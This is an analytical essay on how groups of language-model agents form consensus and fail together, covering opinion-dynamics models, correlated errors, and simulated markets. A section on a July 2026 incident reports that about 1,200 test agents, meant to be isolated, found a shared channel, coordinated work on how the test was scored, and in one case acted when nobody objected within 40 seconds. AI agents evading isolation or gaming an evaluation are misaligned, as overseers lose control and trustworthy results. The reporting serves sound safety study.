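*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) put the magnet equations to a harder test by simulating over 10,000 groups, usually with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages. The agents either judged political statements or chose between two answers to a competition mathematics problem. For politics, each agent had a different short profile of a person to represent, and for mathematics, each had a different worked solution to some other problem. In every round, each agent sent its neighbours a two-sentence message with its position and a reason.

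The links between agents were friendly or unfriendly, which meant that the prompt sorted incoming messages into those from sources the agent tended to agree with and those from sources it tended to disagree with. El and colleagues fitted this rule for the probability that agent i takes position +1 in the next round:

P = σ(β⁺ Σ J⁺ᵢⱼ sⱼ + β⁻ Σ J⁻ᵢⱼ sⱼ + β₀ Σ |Jᵢⱼ| sⱼ + gᵢ)

The sums run over the agent's neighbours j, whose positions sⱼ are +1 or −1. J⁺ᵢⱼ is 1 for a friendly link, J⁻ᵢⱼ is −1 for an unfriendly one, and each is otherwise 0. The term gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its profile and the question. The function σ is the same S-curve as before, written in a different form.

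β₀ is the pull of any neighbour at all, so a friendly neighbour counts for β₀ + β⁺ and an unfriendly one for β₀ − β⁻. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, these came to 3.00 and −0.47. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, even unfriendly neighbours pulled agents towards their own position. Opposing camps need repulsion to hold them apart, and since there was so little of it, groups drifted towards consensus.

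El and colleagues fitted the rule on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Agents seldom change their minds, so a forecast of "no change" would score well on ordinary accuracy. The researchers therefore gave equal weight to agents that switched and agents that stayed, and to each of the two answers. On this scale, a forecast of no change for the next round scores 50. The table shows results on networks that were not used to fit the rule. For whole runs, the score of the best simple forecast is in brackets.

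| Model | Politics, next round | Politics, whole run | Mathematics, next round | Mathematics, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3 | 77.2 (64.0) | 85.0 | 65.9 (55.5) |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75.1 | 66.8 (65.8) | 80.8 | 68.4 (68.3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.8 | 69.2 (65.5) | 85.2 | 64.2 (61.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8 | 69.5 (61.7) | 76.4 | 60.8 (60.5) |

The rule forecasts the next round well, but its forecasts of a whole run from only the opinions agents held before the first message are much weaker. On mathematics, for two of the four models, it had practically no advantage over a simpler rule in which the group's average pulls on every agent equally. It did better at predicting the mix of outcomes. Its forecasts of the share of groups that would keep their majority, lose it or switch sides were off by about 3 percentage points per category for mathematics and 5 for politics, even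 though repeated runs of the same group often ended differently.

Most of these models are small, so the team also ran groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On politics, the rule scored 81.9 for the next round and 70.4 for whole runs, and on mathematics it scored 80.0 and 67.4. These scores are similar to the earlier ones, so the approach seems to work with newer models and with a mixture of them.

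The agents also responded to more than the number of neighbours holding each answer. On mathematics, groups moved from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse, and friendly neighbours with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted strengths were 2.29 and 1.98. In political discussions, three of the four models drifted to the right, and the share of Gemma groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96%.

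### Ordered, but not poised

El and colleagues then asked how far their groups were from a critical point. They divided everything inside σ by a temperature. Higher temperatures made replies more random, and a temperature of 1 left the fitted rule unchanged. They ran the rule for 500 steps at each of 41 temperatures and estimated each group's susceptibility from fluctuations in the size of its net opinion. They took the temperature at which susceptibility peaked as the group's critical point. The average critical temperature was above 1 for all four models and both kinds of question.

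The groups were therefore in the ordered regime, whereas a poised group would be at the peak. Under the two-number rule, this greatly affects how a group responds to a change in bias. In the example with β = 2, raising h from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the net opinion by about 0.001. In a group with β = 1.05 that starts with no bias, the same increase in h moves the net opinion by about 0.07, some sixty times as much.

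In an ordered group, a planted falsehood should therefore fade if too few agents repeat it and take over almost everyone if enough do. The starling view predicts no such threshold. The ordered picture also explains why opinions in El and colleagues' groups hardened over successive rounds. Below the critical temperature, an undecided group is unstable because any slight majority attracts more support.

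The temperature test used only the fitted rule, not live agents. El and colleagues had also picked questions on which repeated answers varied a lot, because interaction would otherwise have had little to change. Not every group of agents is ordered. Some older models follow the majority so weakly that their groups never agree on anything.

### What changes in a larger group

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which introduced the majority force, covers those older models. The experiment used the same kind of list, but with meaningless labels for opinions so that the bias was close to zero. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. If β generally rises as models improve, a type of agent might move from disorder to order, passing through the critical point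 without staying there.

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew. The researchers defined a critical group size, N_c, beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely:

β(N_c) = ½ ln N_c

This came to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The paper compares these sizes with the limit of roughly 200 people for an informal human group. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents split whenever they disagreed, until the groups were small enough to be stable.

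Larger groups can still herd. The formula gives the size at which unanimity fails, but nearly everyone can agree even when the group is not unanimous. With β = 2 and no bias, about 98% of agents share an opinion once the group settles. A group of a thousand such agents would count as uncoordinated because around 20 of them disagree at any moment.

The limit may also be specific to the models of that time. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) points out that order breaks down at some finite size only if the measured β falls below 1 as the group grows, and attributes such a fall to how a model perceives proportions in a long list. Miscounting is probably not the reason, since the 2024 experiments found no major difference in counting performance between short and long lists. When the later study by De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 for three newer models, β stayed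 level or rose slightly and the bias tended to shrink. A higher β and a smaller bias both make it easier for a group to get stuck.

Group size matters in a different way when agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a game in which two at a time each picked a name from a short list and scored points if the names matched. The groups settled on shared names, and they amplified preferences that were faint in individual agents. The researchers then added a committed minority that always used another name, and looked for the size at which it overturned the consensus. They started some groups on the favoured name and others on the disfavoured one, the same comparison as the 15 and six dissenters in the calculation above.

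*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to far larger groups. Agents earned 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered their last five encounters. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the group. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet its groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000.

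For every model and word pair that could reach agreement, the outcome became certain above some group size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000. A lucky early run of matches can decide the result in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the result depends on how agents respond to their memories. As in the *Indirect tipping* experiment, this is evidence that the groups were not near a critical point.

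Memory makes the calculation harder. A group of Llama agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay" once it had six or more members, with no stubborn agents pushing it. Under the two-number rule, a group that starts evenly split should follow its members' leaning. Flint and colleagues could still calculate what large groups would do, but only by tracking the share of agents in each possible state of memory:

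dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. With two words and a memory of up to five encounters, an agent has 1,365 possible states. Each additional remembered encounter roughly quadruples that number, so the method would soon become impractical for agents that keep long records of their work.

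### Objections to the simple laws

Critics can fairly say that all these groups are very simple. Most of the experiments offered only two options. The groups of 24 also formed conventions when they had ten names to choose from, so agreement does not depend on a yes-or-no choice, but the formulas assume one. With ten options, a group may have ten stable states, and an engineer would need a tipping point for each possible switch between them.

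Most of the agents also had little chance to reason. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in the models that offer it, and El and colleagues asked for a gut answer with no working. Deployed agents often reason at length before they act. Reasoning could give an agent evidence of its own, which would strengthen its leaning and shrink the metastable region. It could also lead the agent to treat a large majority as good evidence, which would raise β. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

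The S-curve appeared with five different introductions to the list of opinions, but changing the introduction shifted β and h enough to move some opinion pairs across the boundary. A tipping point measured with one prompt may therefore not hold after a routine edit to the wording.

The assumption that every agent sees every other agent is a more serious problem. The square grids in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* correspond to a magnet whose atoms interact only with their four nearest neighbours. In the exact solution for that magnet, order appears at a strength of about 0.44 per neighbour, or β ≈ 1.76, compared with β = 1 when every agent sees the whole group. So agents that read only a few others need a stronger majority force to stay in agreement. Disfavoured states are also shorter-lived in such magnets, because a patch of the favoured state can form by chance and spread.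 A calculation that assumes full visibility could therefore overestimate how long a sparsely connected group will stay stuck in a disfavoured state.

El and colleagues found that the network can change which side wins. On one question, a group linked at random kept its original majority in all four runs, while a group on a square grid switched sides in all four. They describe such cases as uncommon. Their rule can account for the network because it includes every link, but the links stayed fixed during each run. In practice, agents may choose whom to consult, and an agent that has just met disagreement might look for support elsewhere.

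El and colleagues consider the main limitation of their method to be that it ignores what the messages say. Their agents read each other's reasons, but the rule records only which side each neighbour took. That may be good enough when agents give little reasoning, such as two sentences with a gut answer. It would fail if one agent found a proof, or a persuasive but wrong argument, and sent it to the rest. A single message could then outweigh 50 votes, and a tipping point calculated by counting dissenters would be far too high.

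## The view that AI agents fail together because they share a model

The starling comparison and the magnet equations both describe agents that influence one another. A third view is that most correlated failures among language agents will instead have common causes, most importantly a shared model.

Part of the argument is older than language agents. The usual warning about monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do damage even when nothing unusual happens.

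In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use a vendor's more accurate algorithmic ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the vendor, the second firm gets the second name on the list. If the second firm had its own equally accurate ranking, its favourite would sometimes differ from the first firm's, and under the paper's conditions that favourite is on average a better hire than the second name on a shared list.

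Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can each do best by using the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The loss disappears once the algorithm is nearly perfect, since the two best applicants then get the jobs. Sinanaj and Tardos later worked out the largest possible loss in a related hiring market (*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

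### How similar the mistakes are

Firms could avoid sharing an algorithm by buying from different developers, but this helps only if the developers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. They took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. Leaving out correct answers matters because two accurate models usually agree just by being right.

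On a test with four options per question, two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had been picked at random. On a harder test, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

On the harder test, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and a shared basic design added about 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a buyer can't always tell from the label whether two products are different.

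Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how much two models agree, calculated from the probability each gives to every option, and c_exp is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right should agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. κ tended to be higher for more accurate models.

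*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions containing a trap, and found that weaker models had the most similar failures and Claude Opus 4.7 had the least similar. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the paper measured similarity by how often two models both failed, and a model that rarely fails can't share many failures with any other.

### A thousand agents and a small correlation

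Suppose N agents each fail with probability p in a given hour, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np in either case, but the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The 1 in the brackets comes from individual agents, and (N − 1)ρ comes from pairs of agents. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so in a large group the pair term outweighs the individual term even when the correlation is weak. The table shows this for 1,000 agents that each fail in one hour out of a hundred, which averages ten failures an hour whatever the correlation.

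| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of hourly failures | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 44.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 70.4 | 2 |

No agent in this calculation influences another. A correlation of 0.05 could arise if about 8 agents fail in an ordinary hour and about 231 fail in one hour out of a hundred, perhaps because a badly formatted file reaches all of them. It could also arise if about 9 fail in an ordinary hour and 713 fail in one hour out of a thousand. The correlation shows how much the hourly number of failures varies, but not how many agents fail in the worst hour, and a company that had watched its agents for a month might never have seen a bad hour.

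The last column is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which cannot exceed 1/ρ for any number of agents. Published correlations make this limit very small. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors correlated at 0.591, so 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

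Correlation also weakens the common safeguard of having one agent check another. If each agent fails on 1% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on one task in 10,000. A correlation of 0.05 between their failures makes this about six times as frequent, and a correlation of 0.5 about fifty times. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect when one model graded others. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

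These figures complicate the comparison with starlings. Errors that do not average out as agents are added would be one sign that a group is near-critical, but a shared model also produces such errors, so they would be poor evidence of near-criticality on their own.

### Simulated markets

In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify market volatility in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was already running simulations with other institutions to learn which features of agents produce herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading.

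The speech also mentioned the disruption caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. This was almost purely a common-cause failure. Computers crashed because they had installed the same update, not because other computers had crashed. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also record a concern that shared technical dependencies may create common points of failure across firms.

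Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a preprint from September, tested whether language models trade alike. They split each trader's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder, r. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term approaches zero as traders are added, but the total never falls below the second. This is the earlier formula written for an average instead of a count.

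Seven models answered 64 trading scenarios separately, so none could copy another. The variance floor was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues call this the capability paradox, because better individual models can make the whole system riskier.

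The evidence for the paradox is limited. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The scenarios also varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and the remainder includes the models' responses to all of these. So two capable models might correlate because both respond sensibly to the analysts' opinions.

The team then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model separately in a simulated market with traders that bought and sold at random. With accurate information, a larger share of AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. In another experiment, every trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the price error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Sonnet's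 orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

The experiment had a common cause by design, since every trader read the same false comments. The comments also told traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. It shows that shared information can make a helpful similarity harmful, but the market runs used too few models to show that greater capability makes this worse.

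Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which automated advisers manage the savings of many clients. However many clients there are, their advisers' views are worth at most this many independent investors:

N_eff = 1 / {(1 − h)[ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ)H]}

H measures concentration among AI providers, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a monopoly. h is the share of variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, and ρₓ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers. Kohli took H = 0.66 from chatbot usage, in which one provider had 80.5%, took ρₓ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, and assumed h = 0.4. These values give the equivalent of about 2.0 independent investors. Even with countless providers of equal size, the number would be only 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

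A second formula covers what happens after prices start to fall. If each fall of 1% triggers automatic selling that lowers prices by a further κ%, an initial fall of Δp₀ grows to

Δp₀ / (1 − κ)

This has the same form as the total for a branching ratio, and a κ of 0.8 makes the fall five times as large. The model therefore allows both explanations, with a common cause setting the size of the first fall and a cascade setting how much it grows.

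In the full simulation, concentration among providers had no clear effect on market-wide selling. Replacing the actual market shares with ten equal providers changed the worst five-day falls caused by the advisers by 0.2%, with an uncertainty of 5%. Shared views mostly moved money from one company's stock to another's. The whole market fell when clients' accounts moved into cash together, which happened because simple risk rules cut holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a limit. All the accounts reacted to the same market, whichever model had formed their views. Varying the rules' settings between clients roughly halved the worst falls.

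Concentration did matter when false information reached only one provider. The market fell by 1.05% when that was the largest provider, with 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% however the agents were divided. Concentration also made clients crowd into the same individual shares.

The cascade part of the model was weak. A fragility index predicted later losses equally well with or without κ. In a harsher version, where prices fell in proportion to sales and every client had risk rules, the estimate of κ reached only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger. Common triggers caused most of the damage, as this view predicts, but the triggers were shared risk rules, not a shared AI model. Kohli compares this to the quantitative funds that held similar positions and sold together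 in August 2007.

Kohli's advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. They affect one another only through prices and cannot persuade or mislead each other, so the simulation leaves out the kind of copying that the magnet equations describe. Nagaraj's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) also treats a shared model and a cascade as separate mathematical problems.

### Hard for every model

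Models can fail together just because some tasks are difficult. In one comparison, all five systems failed about 244 of the 423 questions in *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test for AI systems that search the web. That could reflect a shared weakness or just the difficulty of the test.

Suppose two models take a test, and each fails 5% of the questions in the easy half and 55% in the hard half. Within each half, their failures are independent. Each model fails 30% of the whole test, so if their failures were also independent across the whole test, both would fail on 9% of the questions. They actually both fail on about 15%, a correlation of 0.30, although the models have nothing in common.

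Researchers can adjust for this with a method from educational testing:

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, dᵢ is how easy question i is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is an S-shaped curve. After fitting these numbers, they subtract the predicted results from the actual ones and check whether the differences are still correlated.

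In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this to the two sets of test results that Kim and colleagues had used. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The result is especially awkward for this view because Garg co-wrote Kim's study and Raghavan co-wrote the original theory of monoculture.

The same paper shows that the adjustment can go too far. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any correlation, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the method classes the affected questions as hard and attributes the shared errors to difficulty rather than to a shared flaw. The researchers proved that a flexible enough adjustment can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that some monoculture was real in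 the larger set of results, where models still clustered by origin, but they could not tell whether it was real in the smaller set.

In a preliminary check, Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained their trend. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, concluded that difficulty does explain agreement between models in general. Across 27,842 questions, median agreement was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure, but the median correlation remaining after adjustment for difficulty was −0.018.

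That study is weaker evidence than the work of Jo and colleagues, though its general finding agrees with theirs. Zinner published it on the website Future Shock in August with a bot credited as co-author, and the released data are not detailed enough for others to repeat the analysis. The study covers only about 4% of the possible pairs of models. Its two headline numbers are different kinds of measure, so the drop from one to the other exaggerates the effect of the adjustment.

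In a test of ten AI services on 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small positive dependence of 0.068 between models from different families. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce a thousand agents to the equivalent of 20 independent ones. Zinner also found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about four times as frequent, so a dependence that is small under normal conditions may grow when conditions change.

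Whether a company should adjust the correlation between its agents' failures for task difficulty depends on what it wants to know. If a thousand agents receive the same hard task in the same hour, they will fail together, and the unadjusted correlation correctly describes that risk. But a correlation measured on a shared test will be much too high for agents working on a thousand unrelated tasks, because only some of those tasks are hard and the failures largely average out. The adjusted correlation is more useful for deciding whether to buy a second model, because changing suppliers doesn't help with a task that every model fails.

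Asking the same model repeatedly does not help much either. In the experiment on numerical estimates, repeated answers to one question varied almost independently, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032 after adjustment for the run. But they varied around the model's average for that question, so when the average was wrong, more answers only made the group more consistently wrong.

### Cutting the links

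Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Ross and colleagues (in their 64 scenarios) all compared models that had answered alone, so the correlations they found cannot come from a cascade. Measuring how much contact adds to the correlation in a deployed system requires comparing the same agents with and without their links.

An engineer could run a working system on a fixed set of tasks, record which agents fail in each hour, and then repeat the tasks with all contact between agents blocked. If the correlation between agents' failures is 0.20 with contact and 0.15 without it, most of the correlation has a common cause. If it drops to zero without contact, the failures were spreading between agents. The engineer would need to repeat both runs many times, because estimates of correlation are very uncertain when failures are rare.

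Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. The traders in Ross and colleagues' market never wrote to each other, but they all saw a price that their own orders moved. To remove this influence, an experimenter would have to show them a fixed series of prices recorded beforehand. Shared files and databases would also have to be replaced with fixed copies.

Blocking messages also removes information that agents may need, which could cause new failures. A fairer comparison would replace live messages with similar ones recorded in earlier runs. Each agent should get messages from a different run, because sending every agent the same recording could itself make them fail together.

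The test can also measure how much each cause contributes when both are present. Suppose an engineer gives every agent the same false document, and 40 agents fail with the links cut but 100 fail with them in place. The links have multiplied the failures by 2.5, and setting 1/(1 − n) equal to 2.5 gives a branching ratio n of 0.6, as long as the cascade was not close to running out of agents. Fixing the agents' response to the document would prevent all 100 failures, while cutting the links would prevent only 60.

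With the links still cut, the engineer could move half the agents to another model. If failures are as strongly correlated between the two halves as within them, the cause is the shared task or something the models have in common, and changing supplier will not help. Failures might also be more correlated without links than with them, which would mean the agents had been catching each other's mistakes. In that case, isolating the agents to prevent cascades would make correlated failures more common.

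## The view that language agents are organised too differently from flocks

Even agents that influence one another may have little in common with starlings. A starling follows a few neighbours and reacts to their movements within a fraction of a second, whereas a language agent can read messages from hundreds of others, keep notes, compare arguments, take on a role and follow a coordinator. Critics of the analogy think these differences make forecasts based on flocks unreliable, even if cascades among agents turn out to be common.

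### Swarms and tribes

Michael Morris, who researches how human groups form norms and trust, makes a recent version of this argument in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026). He distinguishes swarms from tribes. Members of a swarm perceive and signal only locally. Ants follow their neighbours' scent, and birds stay near several others by reflex, without a leader or a script. A tribe depends on common knowledge. Morris thinks humans first imitated their peers, which gave them norms for working together. They then copied prestigious members, which led to shared ideals and personal sacrifice, and finally came to preserve the ways of the past, which gave them lasting institutions.

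Swarms and tribes should fail differently. According to Morris, a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray, because each member follows its neighbours. A tribe might resist them by checking a strange message against its norms. But unlike a flock, it could also carry out a harmful plan in which hundreds of members do different jobs.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses "swarm" more broadly. Its "unruly swarms" are populations of agents whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by aligning each agent individually, which would include Morris's tribes. For forecasting, the name matters less than whether the agents meet the assumptions behind the physicists' equations.

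### Assumptions that agents can break

The starling models assume locality, so a turn has to pass from bird to bird. A message in a shared record can reach all its readers in one step, so distance between agents and correlation length mean very little. A shared record would also spoil the test of planting a false message in groups of different sizes, because it could produce the result expected near a critical point without any agent passing the message on. If 30% of readers believe the message, the share misled is the same at any group size. The two-number rule for magnets suits a shared record better because it already assumes that every agent sees the whole group.

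That rule does need influence to be symmetrical, and so does Bialek and colleagues' model of starlings, in which each bird influences its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour influences it. Groups without this symmetry may never settle. For example, if one agent always copies a second, and the second always does the opposite of the first, both will keep changing their minds forever.

A coordinator is an extreme case, since it can direct hundreds of agents while paying attention to only a few. Suppose one agent in a group of 1,000 has 10% of the influence and the others share the rest equally. Random errors would average out only about as well as they would among 90 agents with equal influence. If that agent turned against the majority, it would have as much influence as 111 ordinary agents dissenting together.

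Most flock models also assume identical units that follow the same rule. Agents running on the same model may be more alike than any two starlings, but their prompts, roles and budgets can make them respond differently. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can determine how far a riot spreads. Suppose a hundred people each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts alone, which brings in the second, then the third, until all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person. The average threshold would change by only 0.01, so a rule based on averages would not predict the difference in outcome.

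The remaining assumption, made by most of these models, is that the group has no memory. The next step depends only on the present, so a disturbance is over once every bird has settled down. Among language agents, a false message in a shared record can outlast the agent that wrote it and mislead another a week later, so a cascade could die out and start again. But a lasting record isn't enough to make a group a tribe, because an ant's scent trail is also a kind of record and Morris counts ants as a swarm.

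Language agents may make little use of their ability to weigh reasons, which could otherwise undermine any rule based only on counting peers. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language agents with people and search programs in a task where participants could copy each other's guesses. The language agents copied the most. Copying correlated strongly with payoff for two of the search programs (0.87 to 0.90), but only weakly for the default language agent (0.25). Language agents may therefore copy with little regard for whether it helps them, which would make them more like a flock in this respect than the critics suggest.

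### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another during a test found a shared channel and misused it. Morris argues that they behaved as a tribe. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers studied the channel's messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the channel between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

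The channel grew very fast at first. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. If the number of agents had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have passed 2,800 after six hours, but it reached only 76. Perhaps most of the agents likely to look in the right place had already looked there. Many later participants came from new sets of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so the total of 1,200 is a poor measure of how contagious the activity was.

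The events of 11 July look more like a cascade. About 20% of the active agents were taking part in one joint project when an agent confirmed a promising result. Within hours, participation rose to over 90% of 533 agents. Wijk and colleagues counted only agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours beforehand, so new arrivals did not cause the jump. Some agents who joined may have taken part only briefly.

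The fitted opinion models would predict fast mass joining once a group passes its tipping point. It would also happen if all the agents read the same announcement and separately decided that the project was worthwhile. That would still be a cascade, because one agent's message changed what the others did, but it would have one large step instead of a chain of them. The timing of each decision could help to distinguish the two. In a chain, an agent that has not yet joined becomes more likely to join as others do, whereas after a single announcement, when it decides depends only on when it reads the message.

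The agents also had a lot in common before they made contact. About 95% ran on the same model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in how the test was scored, 25 had an assignment or a place in a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These categories overlap, and the researchers had little time to check the results. The shared goal explains why so many agents were ready to join, but not why they joined that morning, since their tasks had not changed. One agent's reasoning included both a common cause and copying ("task impossible, peers doing it").

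Coordinators clearly mattered too. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it, often through intermediaries. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became busier. No starling has such a role, but leadership alone probably can't explain the mass joining, since for 75 of the 100 agents the classifier found no assignment among their reasons for joining.

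The agents also made rules, including words for pausing or vetoing an action. In one case, an agent asked the others to consent to a step and dropped the plan when one of them objected. In the opinion models, one objection in a group of hundreds would have almost no effect. But the rules did not always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a proposal and went ahead when nobody replied.

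Morris sees these rules as part of a culture, along with the agents' willingness to risk their own tasks for the group and their use of signatures to prove who wrote a message. But Wijk and colleagues, who relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, warn that these systems may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. One researcher also told them that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments so readily. Anthropic, another AI developer, reports that current agents stumble when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Rao, in *walter mitty effects in ai incident*, writes that some observers saw an early machine civilisation in the incident, while security sceptics saw a badly isolated test.

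Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the project's main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators do not know why. Activity then fell sharply, but this doesn't show that the group depended on its leaders, because many ordinary members stopped too and the project had produced little that helped with the test. Some of the project's habits survived when a later set of agents rediscovered the channel and adopted the signatures, as Morris would expect of an institution.

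### Different units, similar laws

Physicists can reply that the inner workings of a system's units often matter very little. Near a critical point, for example, very different materials can follow the same equations. Their behaviour there still depends on how far influence reaches, how many dimensions the system has, and whether each unit chooses between two options or among many directions. On this argument, the difference between a starling's brain and an agent's language model doesn't matter. But a shared record changes how far influence reaches, so physicists would need evidence from groups of agents that share a record.

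Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that works like Reddit. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made there by roughly 185,000 agents during the site's first eight months. As on human sites, a few posts attracted enormous discussions and most attracted hardly any. The percentage growth in a post's comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, much as earlier research had found on Twitter.

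Among humans on Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but among agents on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for downvotes, the author's standing and contentious topics, and its cause is unknown.

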